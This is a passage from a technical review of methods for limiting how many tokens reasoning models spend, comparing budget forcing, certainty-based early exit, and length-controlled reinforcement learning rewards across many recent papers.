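accuracy = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

In the paper's main run at 512 tokens, 37.4 percent of responses finished, and 99.0 percent of those were correct. The lenient scorer counted 31.8 percent of the rest as correct. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9 percent.

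By the same formula and at these rates, about 91 percent of traces would have to finish for thinking to match the 93.1 percent that the model scored without thinking at 512 tokens. On GSM8K, reaching that share took a limit of 2,048 tokens. On MATH500, thinking was still behind at 2,048 tokens, scoring 54.8 percent against 68.4 without thinking, and slightly ahead at 4,096, with 71.0 against 68.6.

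*The Coupling Tax* also argues that the penalty grows with model size, since Qwen3.5-27B scored only 18.4 percent with thinking at 512 tokens. The longer traces of the newer Qwen3.5 generation explain the results better than size does. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5 percent, far below the almost equally large Qwen3-8B, while the larger Qwen3-32B scored 60.0 percent on a sample of 120 problems.

It matters a good deal whether the software only cuts the response off or also forces an answer. The first three settings in the table only cut it off. The paper also describes a version that stopped the reasoning at 256 tokens and reserved another 256 for the answer. Its accuracy was 56.0 percent, the same as in the ordinary 512-token run, and the paper concludes that short reasoning is poor reasoning even when the answer has room. However, the average length and the share of responses that hit the limit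 were also identical in the two runs. That would be very unlikely if the reservation had taken effect, so this result is best set aside.

The last row of the table is a better test, in which the software passed the unfinished trace to the model in non-thinking mode and had it write a separate answer. Accuracy rose from 18.0 to 67.6 percent, so an unfinished trace can be quite useful. On 106 harder problems from MATH500, where every trace was still unfinished at 1,024 tokens, a separate answer raised accuracy from 10.4 to 35.8 percent.

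On GSM8K, though, giving a separate answer after partial reasoning was still much worse than answering with no thinking. The model was probably stating a number based on half-finished reasoning, because the second pass added only about 8 tokens on average. In non-thinking mode it averaged 147, which presumably included some working.

The amount of thinking a model needs depends on the problem. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) define the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest cap at and above which a model keeps at least 95 percent of its uncapped accuracy. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 problems from each of three sets, with caps from 256 to 4,096 thinking tokens. The "uncapped" runs were limited to 10,000 tokens.

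| Problems | Minimum sufficient budget | 95% confidence interval | Uncapped accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 256 to 512 | 74.0 |
| MATH500 | 256 | 256 to 4,096 | 62.5 |
| AIME, 1983 to 2024 | none found | – | 59.5 |

The 256-token cap was the smallest tested, so the true minimum could be lower, and for MATH500 the interval covers every cap tested. The uncapped accuracy on MATH500 is also far below the 91.6 percent that Huang and colleagues report for the same model with a higher limit, and a weak uncapped run makes a small cap look sufficient. The 10,000-token ceiling may have lowered that accuracy, and so may the practice of always choosing the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against for R1 models because it can cause repetition.

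This cap applied only to thinking, so the model still had thousands of tokens in its answer to solve the problem step by step. That may be why 256 thinking tokens appeared to be enough here, while Qwen3-8B did so badly on GSM8K when its reasoning and answer had to share 512 tokens. Counting the answer tokens would show whether the model reasoned less overall or moved some of its reasoning into the answer.

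On AIME, 56.5 percent of the uncapped traces finished, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5 percent of those gave the right answer. The rest reached the token ceiling, and only 11.5 percent of those were correct. On the last five problems of each exam, usually the hardest, all 18 finished responses were correct and none of the 41 unfinished ones were.

Oladri and colleagues conclude that more tokens would not have helped the traces that failed to finish. Their test can't establish this because it capped traces at 10,000 tokens, but *The Markovian Thinker* reports results that allow a rough check. The same 7-billion-parameter model solved 36.7 percent of AIME 2025 under the 10,000-token cap and 40.5 percent with 32,000 tokens in *The Markovian Thinker*. The two tests decoded differently, but the extra tokens seem to have helped only a little.

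### Stopping when the model seems certain

A fixed cap treats every problem alike. Early exit instead lets the software end a trace once some signal suggests that the answer is ready. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities as the signal. Every 1,000 thinking tokens, the software adds the opening of a final answer to a copy of the trace and has the model fill in the number. It then takes the lowest probability that the model gave to any token of that number:

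certainty = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If the certainty reaches a threshold, the software ends the reasoning and returns the answer. Otherwise the model continues reasoning as if the check had not happened. If three answer tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.999, the certainty is the minimum, 0.97, so the reasoning would stop with a threshold of 0.96 but not with 0.98. Using the minimum makes sense for numerical answers because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

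The researchers simulated the rule on saved traces from 64 runs of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved an average of 14.3 problems per run with the full 32,000-token allowance, 14.0 with a threshold of 0.99, and 13.4 with 0.96. The stricter threshold saved more than two million tokens in total, or a little over 1,000 for each of the 1,920 responses, which is useful but modest for competition problems.

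High certainty was a poor guide to correctness for this model. Nogueira and colleagues also scored the runs, giving one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero when the certainty never reached the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, the model scored −0.78 with 14.0 right answers, so it must have given about 14.8 wrong ones. Roughly half of the answers that passed the threshold were therefore wrong.

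Answers that passed early were more reliable, and the score would have peaked at 6.91 if the software had stopped accepting answers after 11,000 tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did much better, with about 21 right answers and 4 wrong ones. So the threshold has to be set separately for each model. The raw probabilities also cannot replace Zhang and colleagues' trained correctness probe, which was well calibrated.

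Software could also save tokens by abandoning traces that will never finish. Oladri and colleagues trained probes to predict which traces these are from activations in the first few hundred tokens. Given one trace that finished and one that didn't, their best probe picked the one that finished about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using it would be impractical because it would discard too many traces that would have finished.

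### Reasoning that continues in the answer

A model may keep reasoning after its trace is closed. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 525 long traces from the s1 collection and then applied budget forcing. When the software prompted it for a final answer to a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, the model correctly gave 18, then kept questioning that answer until it ran out of tokens.

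The paper reports that between 75 and 87 percent of this model's steps were incomplete, but that count includes thinking steps that the software interrupted, so it doesn't measure how often the model kept reasoning in its answer. Response lengths are better evidence of that. When the software allowed one step of 256 thinking tokens, the model averaged 638 tokens in total, so it wrote at least 380 on average after the switch to the answer. Before this training, the model averaged 224 tokens in total. Reinforcement learning that penalized long and incomplete responses cut the average to 268.

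Capping thinking may save a user less money than expected, because the model can do the same reasoning in its answer. Developers can make the limit firm by also capping the answer, or by leaving room only for a number, as Nogueira and colleagues did by allowing four tokens. But the model may still need that reasoning, and losing it is probably what hurt Qwen3-8B when it answered in about eight tokens.

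In the s1 experiments, the software closes the trace, so the perfect Control score is not evidence that the model complied with a limit. The model only has to answer once the trace is closed, and the small model in Tarunokusumo and Cunha's tests did not do that reliably.

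## Training models to follow a requested length

Training might teach a model to plan for a token limit, whereas software can only end the trace when it reaches the limit. The training of DeepSeek-R1 and s1 did not reward keeping to a requested length. Length-controlled reinforcement learning does, by basing the reward for each response on both its length and its answer.

### The rewards behind L1

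Aggarwal and Welleck introduced the best-known method of this kind in March 2025, calling it length controlled policy optimization. It uses GRPO on questions with checkable answers, with two changes. Every training question ends with the instruction "Think for n tokens", where n is a random whole number between 100 and 4,000. The reward then includes a penalty for missing that number:

exact reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − α × |target − tokens used|

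The constant α is the price of each token of error, which the paper fixes at 0.0003. For users who want a maximum instead of an exact length, a second reward multiplies correctness by a length factor:

maximum reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) × clip(α × (limit − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the factor between 0 and 1. The paper gives a value of α only for the exact reward, but using the same value for both shows how they differ:

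| Response | Exact reward | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens under | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, exactly on the number | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens over | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, exactly on the number | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens over | −0.3 | 0 |

Both rewards penalize extra tokens gradually instead of enforcing a hard limit. One token past the limit lowers the reward by 0.0003, the same as any other token, and a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens over still earns a higher reward than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Under the exact reward, running 1,000 tokens past the target increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. Under the maximum reward, running 1,000 tokens past the limit increases the expected reward if it makes a correct answer more than two and a half times as likely. A model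 that learned these rewards perfectly would therefore still exceed some limits, mostly on problems where extra reasoning helps a lot.

A penalty as small as 0.0003 per token can produce precise control over length because GRPO compares responses to the same question and scales the differences. Suppose four responses are all correct and miss the target by 0, 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91. GRPO converts these to scores of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In this group, length matters as much as correctness would in a group with both right and wrong answers.

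The same thing happens under the exact reward when all four answers are wrong. But under the maximum reward, four wrong answers all earn zero, so the model learns nothing about length from that group. It therefore gets no training to stay within the limit on questions it always fails, where long traces are most likely. L1 is partly protected from this because its maximum version starts from the exact version and continues to use the exact reward for prompts that request an exact length.

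### How closely L1 kept to its targets

Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and already trained with reinforcement learning on the same 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained the exact version for 700 steps and the maximum version for another 120, capping rollouts at 4,000 tokens. In testing, they allowed up to 8,000 tokens and set targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600, all within the trained range.

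The paper's headline result is a mean length error of about 3 percent on mathematics and 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in this measure. The appendix also gives the root-mean-square error, in which they can't cancel and large misses count for more, and reports both measures again after 500 further training steps.

| Tasks | Mean error (%) | Root-mean-square error (%) | Mean error after more training (%) | Root-mean-square error after more training (%) |
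|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| General reasoning | 21.2 | 31.4 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| General knowledge | 40.5 | 42.6 | 23.6 | 33.5 |

On mathematics, the typical miss was therefore about 18 percent, or roughly 190 tokens for a target of 1,024. That is still good control compared with Qwen3-8B without length training, which Verma found averaged 69 percent over a limit of 256 tokens. The extra training nearly halved the typical miss on mathematics, but the mean error stayed at 3 percent and so did not reflect the improvement. The stricter model answered slightly less accurately at large targets, as would be expected if it had previously exceeded the target on problems where extra tokens helped.

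On general knowledge, the two measures are almost equal, which suggests that most misses were in the same direction. The largest errors came at high targets on MMLU, where long reasoning helps little, so the model probably stopped before reaching the target. Stopping early would be a failure for a user who wanted an exact length, but not for one who wanted a maximum.

At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing, the method used in s1. Both methods used the DeepScaleR model, so the gap reflects the difference between training a model to keep its reasoning within a limit and using software to interrupt it. L1 seems to have shortened its reasoning partly by checking less, since words associated with self-correction were about half as frequent in its 512-token responses as in its 4,096-token responses.

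Length control somewhat reduced accuracy on the hardest problems. The original DeepScaleR model, which could use 24,000 tokens, scored 40.2 percent on AIME 2024. A version trained with the 4,000-token cap but no length targets scored 32.1 percent, while the maximum version of L1 scored 27.3 percent and the exact version scored 24.8 percent. On average across four sets of mathematics problems, however, the maximum version matched the version without length targets, and the exact version scored only about 1 percent lower.

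The error figures above describe the exact version. Results from other groups raise doubts about how reliably the maximum version transfers to a new starting model. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained their own copy from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With a limit of 3,600 tokens, it averaged 572 tokens on GSM8K and 1,753 on MATH500, but 5,214 on AIME 2025, which is 45 percent over the limit. *SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that L1's maximum version averaged 1,533 tokens on the MATH problems with a limit of 512 and 1,545 with a limit of 3,600. If those figures are right, changing the limit had almost no effect, and the average response at the lower limit was about three times the limit.

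Aggarwal and Welleck's own model did much better. At one of its short settings, it averaged 541 tokens on MATH and was also more accurate than the model in the *SABER* comparison (78.3 percent against 71.2). The other groups may have used a weaker copy. Even so, a developer who applies the method to another model should measure how well that model follows the requested length instead of assuming it will match L1.

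### Reminders during the reasoning

L1 receives the requested length once, at the start, and must track its own progress. *BudgetThinker* adds reminders by inserting eight special tokens at equal intervals, each marking another eighth of the budget, so the same eight work for any budget. Inserting a special token after every 50 tokens would instead require 200 different special tokens for a budget of 10,000.

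The training has two stages. In the first, models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learn from 41,000 worked examples. Each example's budget is the length of its answer rounded up to the next multiple of 50, so every example finishes just in time. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward of up to 0.7 for correctness, 0.15 for format and 0.15 for length:

length part = 0.15 × max(1 − γ × ((budget − tokens used) / budget)², 0)

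Here γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it, so the length part reaches zero at 25 percent over. The prompt specifies an answer "within" the budget, but the reward also penalizes using too little of it. A response that uses half the budget loses 25 percent of the length part, while one 10 percent over loses only 16 percent. Correctness again dominates the reward, since a correct answer in the right format earns at least 0.85 at any length, while a wrong answer that uses exactly its budget earns 0.3.

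Reinforcement learning began with a budget of 6,000 tokens, moved down through 4,000 and 3,000 to 2,000, and ended with a mixture of all four. The table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within its budget on MATH500 without being cut off:

| Budgets used in training so far | Within 2,000 (%) | Within 4,000 (%) | Within 6,000 (%) | Within 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
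| 6,000 down to 2,000 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| The same, then all four mixed | 79.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

The finished model therefore went over a 2,000-token budget on one problem in five. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model writing shorter responses in general, since training with budgets of 4,000 tokens and below also raised compliance at 10,000, which a model can achieve by writing less. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the responses that finished within budget used more of it than those of ThinkPrune, a model trained for shorter reasoning without the special tokens, which often stopped well short of the limit.

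The reminders seem to help. With them, the gap between response length and budget closed faster and more steadily during reinforcement learning, and accuracy on MATH500 was higher. Marking eighths of the budget also worked better than inserting a token at fixed intervals. On AIME 2024, however, the trained and original models both scored 28.9 percent at 10,000 tokens, and the trained model was only 1.5 points better at 2,000. In the accuracy tests, the software also cut off any trace that reached the limit, so those scores reflect both the model's learned control of length and the enforced cap.

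### Budgets that the model sets itself

A user who can control length still has to choose one, and Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *CODA* that a length badly matched to the problem's difficulty either lowers accuracy or wastes tokens. Li and colleagues avoid this choice by having the model write its own budget before it starts the solution, though a user can still set the budget instead.

Their model first learns the format from 3,630 examples, then goes through reinforcement learning on 30,000 problems. Its reward drops by 0.4 if it announces a budget larger than the number of tokens the original model needed for a correct answer. A second component of the reward compares the response's actual length with the announced budget. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, this component falls to its minimum of 0.5 for a correct answer or −0.5 for a wrong one. As in L1, correctness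 matters more than length, since even the worst correct response scores 0.1 and the best wrong one scores 0.

A correct answer earns the most reward at the short end of the range the tolerance allows. With a fixed tolerance of 50 percent, a model that writes 1,000 tokens therefore earns the most by announcing a budget of 2,000. Li and colleagues saw announced budgets grow in this way late in training. Starting with a very loose tolerance and steadily tightening it to 10 percent gave better results.

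| Problems | Original accuracy (%) | Original tokens | Trained accuracy (%) | Trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.1 | 2,865 | 84.1 | 1,232 |
| MATH500 | 74.9 | 5,327 | 78.5 | 2,327 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.2 | 14,444 | 21.1 | 4,288 |

The budget rewards contributed little to the GSM8K result, since training only for format and correctness gave 84.6 percent accuracy at 1,258 tokens. The budget rewards had a larger effect on AIME, where the simpler training still left responses averaging 11,095 tokens.

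Li and colleagues measured adherence on other versions of the model. When the first training stage used GSM8K examples, 97.7 percent of responses on GSM8K and 95.8 percent on MATH came within 50 percent of the announced budget. That standard is generous, since a budget of 1,000 tokens allows anything from 500 to 1,500. Only 65 percent of responses came within 20 percent of the budget. When the first stage used s1's long traces instead, accuracy on MATH was 74.2 percent rather than 63.5, but only 71 to 80 percent of responses came within 50 percent of the budget.

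A budget the model sets itself is also easier to meet than one set by someone else, because the model can succeed by predicting its usual length instead of changing it. Sheng and colleagues had already found that reasoning models' activations contain such a prediction before the trace begins. The prediction can help someone decide whether to wait, but it doesn't give them control over the trace's length.

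A better test is to have the user set the budget. Li and colleagues tried budgets from 50 to 2,000 tokens and found that average length rose linearly with the requested budget. However, the line started above zero, and it started higher on MATH500 than on the easier GSM8K. They suggest correcting for this with a conversion formula, but the user would need a different formula for each level of difficulty. The user would then have to judge difficulty in advance, which self-set budgets were supposed to make unnecessary.

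### Rewards that work against the budget

*SABER* replaces a continuous range of budgets with four modes. FastThink and CoreThink give the model a token limit, DeepThink sets no limit, and NoThink skips the reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues measured how many thinking tokens the original model used on each training problem. For most of the problems it had solved, they then set a limit one tier lower. If a problem had taken up to 4,096 tokens, the new limit was 128, and if it had taken up to 16,384, the new limit was 4,096. Training used only 2,000 problems, half in mathematics and half in programming.

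Correct answers earn 1 and any overrun costs 0.4. To stop the model from abandoning reasoning altogether, a second penalty of 0.4 applies to traces shorter than a fifth of the original, or more than 1.2 times as long. For many problems, these two penalties conflict. Suppose the original trace had 3,000 tokens, so that the new limit is 128 and the shortest acceptable trace is 600:

| Thinking tokens | Penalty for exceeding 128 | Penalty for falling below 600 | Reward if correct |
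|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 400 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The model gets no more reward for obeying the limit than for ignoring it, and it gets less for moving closer to the limit without reaching it. The same conflict arises for every problem with a 128-token limit and an original trace longer than 640 tokens.

This probably explains why FastThink uses far more than 128 thinking tokens, the limit it appears to correspond to. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2,899 thinking tokens in this mode and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,563. Zhao and colleagues report average lengths but not how often the models exceeded their budgets. Their modes work better as effort settings than as token limits. The smaller model originally averaged 8,042 tokens, which fell to 5,353 with DeepThink and 3,294 with CoreThink, and all three modes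 were more accurate than the original. For the larger model, FastThink lowered accuracy from 91.5 to 86.5 percent.

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *BARD*, show the opposite failure, in which a reward favors staying within the budget too strongly. Their reward multiplies a correctness score by a length score, which is 1 within the limit and falls steadily beyond it. When they added the two scores instead, the model kept to its budgets very well but became much less accurate. Under addition, a wrong answer within the limit earns 1, the same as a correct answer far beyond it, so a quick guess is the safe choice on a hard problem.

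Niu and colleagues attribute this problem to adding the correctness and length rewards, but L1's exact reward also adds them and doesn't have this problem. With L1's reward, a wrong answer of the requested length scores higher than a correct one only if the correct one misses that length by more than 3,333 tokens. The weight on length relative to correctness seems to matter more than whether the two rewards are added or multiplied.

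### Learning what the number means

*BARD* transfers reasoning ability and budget control from large models to a smaller one, Qwen3-8B-Base. DeepSeek-R1 writes a full trace for each question, and Qwen3-32B compresses it to fit each of three randomly chosen token budgets. The small model trains on the compressed traces, each paired with its budget, before reinforcement learning. *CtrlCoT* (2026) trains on similar data without reinforcement learning. Each problem in its data has several traces, and each trace is paired with a request for approximately its number of tokens.

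In s1's training data, each question had one trace and one limit, so the model could predict the length from the question without using the limit. When the same question appears with budgets of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the model needs the budget to determine which trace to write. The amount of data may matter too, since *BARD* used 390,000 examples with budgets and s1 used 1,000.

When Niu and colleagues skipped these examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, the resulting model ignored the budget completely. They conclude that the examples are indispensable, but this can't be true in general, because L1 learned to follow its targets without them. A more likely explanation is that their multiplicative reward gives every wrong answer zero, whatever its length, so a model that hasn't yet learned to follow budgets gets little guidance on hard problems. L1's exact reward depends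 on length even when the answer is wrong.

Niu and colleagues tested budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens and describe the traces as close to or slightly below the requested length, but their scores suggest weaker control in places. Each score is the average of accuracy and the share of traces within budget. On AIME 2024 with a budget of 3,000 tokens, the score was 0.444, so the two add up to 0.888. At least 11 percent of traces must therefore have exceeded the budget, even if the model solved no problems. If it solved 30 percent of them, 41 percent of traces exceeded the budget.

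The sum was higher at 500 tokens (1.018), even though accuracy falls as the budget shrinks, so the model must have kept to the 500-token budget more often than to the 3,000-token one. One possible reason is that the random choice of budgets produced many more short examples than long ones.

### New tasks, unseen budgets and agents

Coarse control seems to transfer to new subjects better than exact control. L1's length errors were much larger outside mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter *SABER* model, trained only on mathematics and programming, still used more tokens in its deeper modes on logic puzzles, averaging 2,166 with FastThink, 3,039 with CoreThink and 4,401 with DeepThink.

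In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace numeric budgets with difficulty tags. They argue that models may not interpret precise token instructions reliably and that users can rarely know the right budget in advance. They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to respond to the tags "[Easy]" and "[Hard]", which the models can also choose themselves. In one example, the model wrote 1,144 tokens to find the base-2 logarithm of 64 with the hard tag and fewer than 400 with the easy one. Tags may well be the more practical interface, but they don't help a user who has a fixed token budget.

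Few of these studies test budgets outside the trained range. *BudgetThinker*'s limit of 10,000 tokens was higher than any used in its reinforcement learning, but a looser limit is easier to meet. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters as agents, mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes requests by writing Python code over many turns. The budget covered the whole task and limited tokens (including thinking tokens), calls to other software, or steps. At every turn, the prompt stated the total budget and how much remained.

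The untrained models struggled to finish within budget despite this running count. Training them only to complete the task, with the budget still in the prompt, wasn't enough. Penalizing them for exceeding the budget increased both the number of tasks completed within budget and what Lamb and colleagues call natural compliance, where the agent stays within budget without being cut off. The agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. With step budgets, the gains carried over to a different set of AppWorld tasks and to another benchmark, ASTRA, without further training. Steps are much easier to count than tokens, so gains with token budgets may not transfer the same way.

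Lamb and colleagues also compared different ways of penalizing overspending. One of them, which they call Gate-Neg, gives −1 to any run that exceeds the budget, successful or not. Applied to a single response with a limit of 2,000 tokens, it ranks the outcomes differently from the earlier rewards:

| Reward | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck, exact | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
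| Aggarwal and Welleck, maximum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *BudgetThinker* | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Lamb and colleagues, Gate-Neg | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

(These figures assume α = 0.0003 for both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, a correctly formatted response for *BudgetThinker*, and no penalty from Zhao and colleagues' rule on unusually short or long traces.)

Only Gate-Neg scores a wrong answer within the limit higher than a correct one beyond it. In Lamb and colleagues' tests, it generally produced the strongest natural compliance, but a smoother penalty that grows with the size of the overrun more often produced the most tasks completed within budget. Developers can therefore train a model to stay within a limit more reliably, but they may lose some performance.

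The models in all these experiments have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Lamb and colleagues note that a much larger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also trained with a fixed penalty for exceeding a budget. Its developers trained a separate expert model for each of several effort levels, then combined the experts into one model. This is evidence that length rewards are practical at a larger scale for teaching a model to use different effort levels. It doesn't show that they can teach a model of that size to follow an arbitrary token budget.

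## How training rewards and caps set a model's usual length

Most training runs don't specify a length, but they still shape how long a model usually reasons. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize extra tokens. If an extra check turns one wrong answer in fifty into a right one, training makes the longer responses more likely, because the 49 checks that changed nothing don't lower the reward.

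R1-Zero was trained with a reward of this kind, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes as covering only the accuracy and format of the response. Many researchers took the growing length of its responses as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain part of the growth differently. They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, which R1-Zero started from, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but the responses that contained such passages weren't necessarily more accurate. They also found a flaw in the training algorithm.

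### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO scores each response, then divides the resulting update by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose two wrong answers both score −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000. Each token in the short answer gets a penalty of −0.00058, and each token in the long one gets a tenth of that. Because training discourages long wrong answers less, the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. For correct answers, the same division favors short responses.

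Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's own length. It also stops dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward's rise slowed, responses kept growing with GRPO but mostly stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Because responses still grew under Dr. GRPO, some of the added reasoning seems to have been useful. The researchers also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all of them had the same flaw of dividing by response length.

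It is less clear how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias shortens responses when a model is usually right and lengthens them when it is usually wrong. It describes the net effect as small because the two effects roughly balance in a single GRPO step, but reports a stronger drift toward short responses in GSPO, a related algorithm. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small change on 100 GSM8K problems, where GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO, but hard questions alone could produce some of that gap.

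A common alternative, averaging over all the tokens in a group, introduces a different bias. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this method weights correct and wrong answers in proportion to their average lengths. If wrong answers are twice as long on average, they get twice the weight.

The reward can also favor length. When a model is trained on human preferences, its score comes from a judgment of quality rather than an answer key, and longer responses often score better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales rewards to account for length, the average was almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

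### Penalties that shorten responses in general

L1 learned to follow a length given in each prompt. Other methods shorten a model's responses across the board and leave the user nothing to set. One difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty, because a fixed penalty that is right early in training may be too harsh later. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let it adjust itself. The developer picks an average budget, and each response earns

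reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − λ × max((tokens used − budget) / budget, 0)

After each training step, the algorithm raises the multiplier λ if the batch's average response length was over the budget and lowers it if the average was under. Once responses are short enough, λ can fall to zero, and training is then ordinary GRPO. Responses within the budget receive no penalty, because an earlier version that kept rewarding shorter responses below the budget led the model to give extremely short answers.

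The multiplier also has a ceiling, equal to the budget divided by the difference between the rollout cap and the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, the ceiling is 1. At that ceiling, a correct answer that fills the whole cap scores 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong answer, and any shorter correct answer scores more. The model therefore can't raise its score by replacing a long correct answer with a quick wrong guess.

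Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, remove the need to choose a budget. For each question, the model writes ten responses, and the budget is the median length of the correct ones. Harder questions therefore get larger budgets, and the budgets shrink as the model becomes more concise. A correct response shorter than the budget earns

reward = min(1, cos(π × tokens used / (2 × budget)) + 0.8)

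and everything else earns zero.

The reward drops abruptly at the budget, although the paper describes the penalty as smooth. A correct response gets the full reward up to about 87 percent of the budget. The reward then falls gradually to 0.8 just below the budget and is zero at the budget. Because the budget is the median length of the correct responses, if those have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, only the first gets any reward. If only one of the ten responses is correct, its length is the budget, so it gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The model may therefore learn little from the problems it most often gets wrong.

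The two papers report these averages, the first over four sets of mathematics problems and the second over five benchmarks that also cover science, programming and following instructions:

| Training | Starting model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,176 | 3,484 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,176 | 2,462 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
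| GRPO alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,940 | 4,892 | 46.7 | 44.5 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9,940 | 2,914 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HMPO | Qwen3.5-9B | 23,065 | 12,447 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| HMPO | Qwen3.5-35B | 16,863 | 9,698 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| HMPO | Qwen3.5-122B | 13,880 | 11,187 | 88.2 | 88.1 |

LACONIC cut tokens by 52 and 71 percent, and HMPO cut them by 46, 42 and 19 percent. Most of the average accuracy losses were small, but some losses on the hardest problems were larger. On AIME 2024, LACONIC lowered DeepScaleR's accuracy from 38.8 to 34.8 percent and R1-Distill's from 30.0 to 24.2 percent. On AIME 2025, HMPO lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by about 3 points but did not lower the 122-billion-parameter model's.

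Surprisingly, training with GRPO alone, which had no length penalty, cut DeepScaleR's tokens by a third and R1-Distill's by half. These reductions were well over half the size of LACONIC's. The likely cause is the rollout cap of 4,000 tokens, if the comparison runs used the same cap as LACONIC. In testing, the models could write up to 32,000 tokens.

### Credit for parts of a response

A length penalty treats useful and pointless corrections alike, while segment-level credit aims to distinguish them. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from traces that reach the right answer and then abandon it. Ordinary GRPO lowers the probability of every token in such a trace, including the reasoning that found the answer. The paper's method, DASH, checks each answer the trace gives along the way and scores the stretch of reasoning that led to it, positively if the answer is right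 and negatively if it is wrong. Each repeated confirmation of the same right answer adds less to the score.

On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DASH and Dr. GRPO together averaged 59.5 percent, compared with 58.1 for Dr. GRPO alone and 57.0 for GRPO. It abandoned approaches midway 41 percent less often than with Dr. GRPO alone, but its responses were 0.03 percent longer, so it saved no tokens. That isn't very surprising, because repeated confirmations still earn a little credit, and this version of DASH left out the penalty for continuing at length after a wrong turn.

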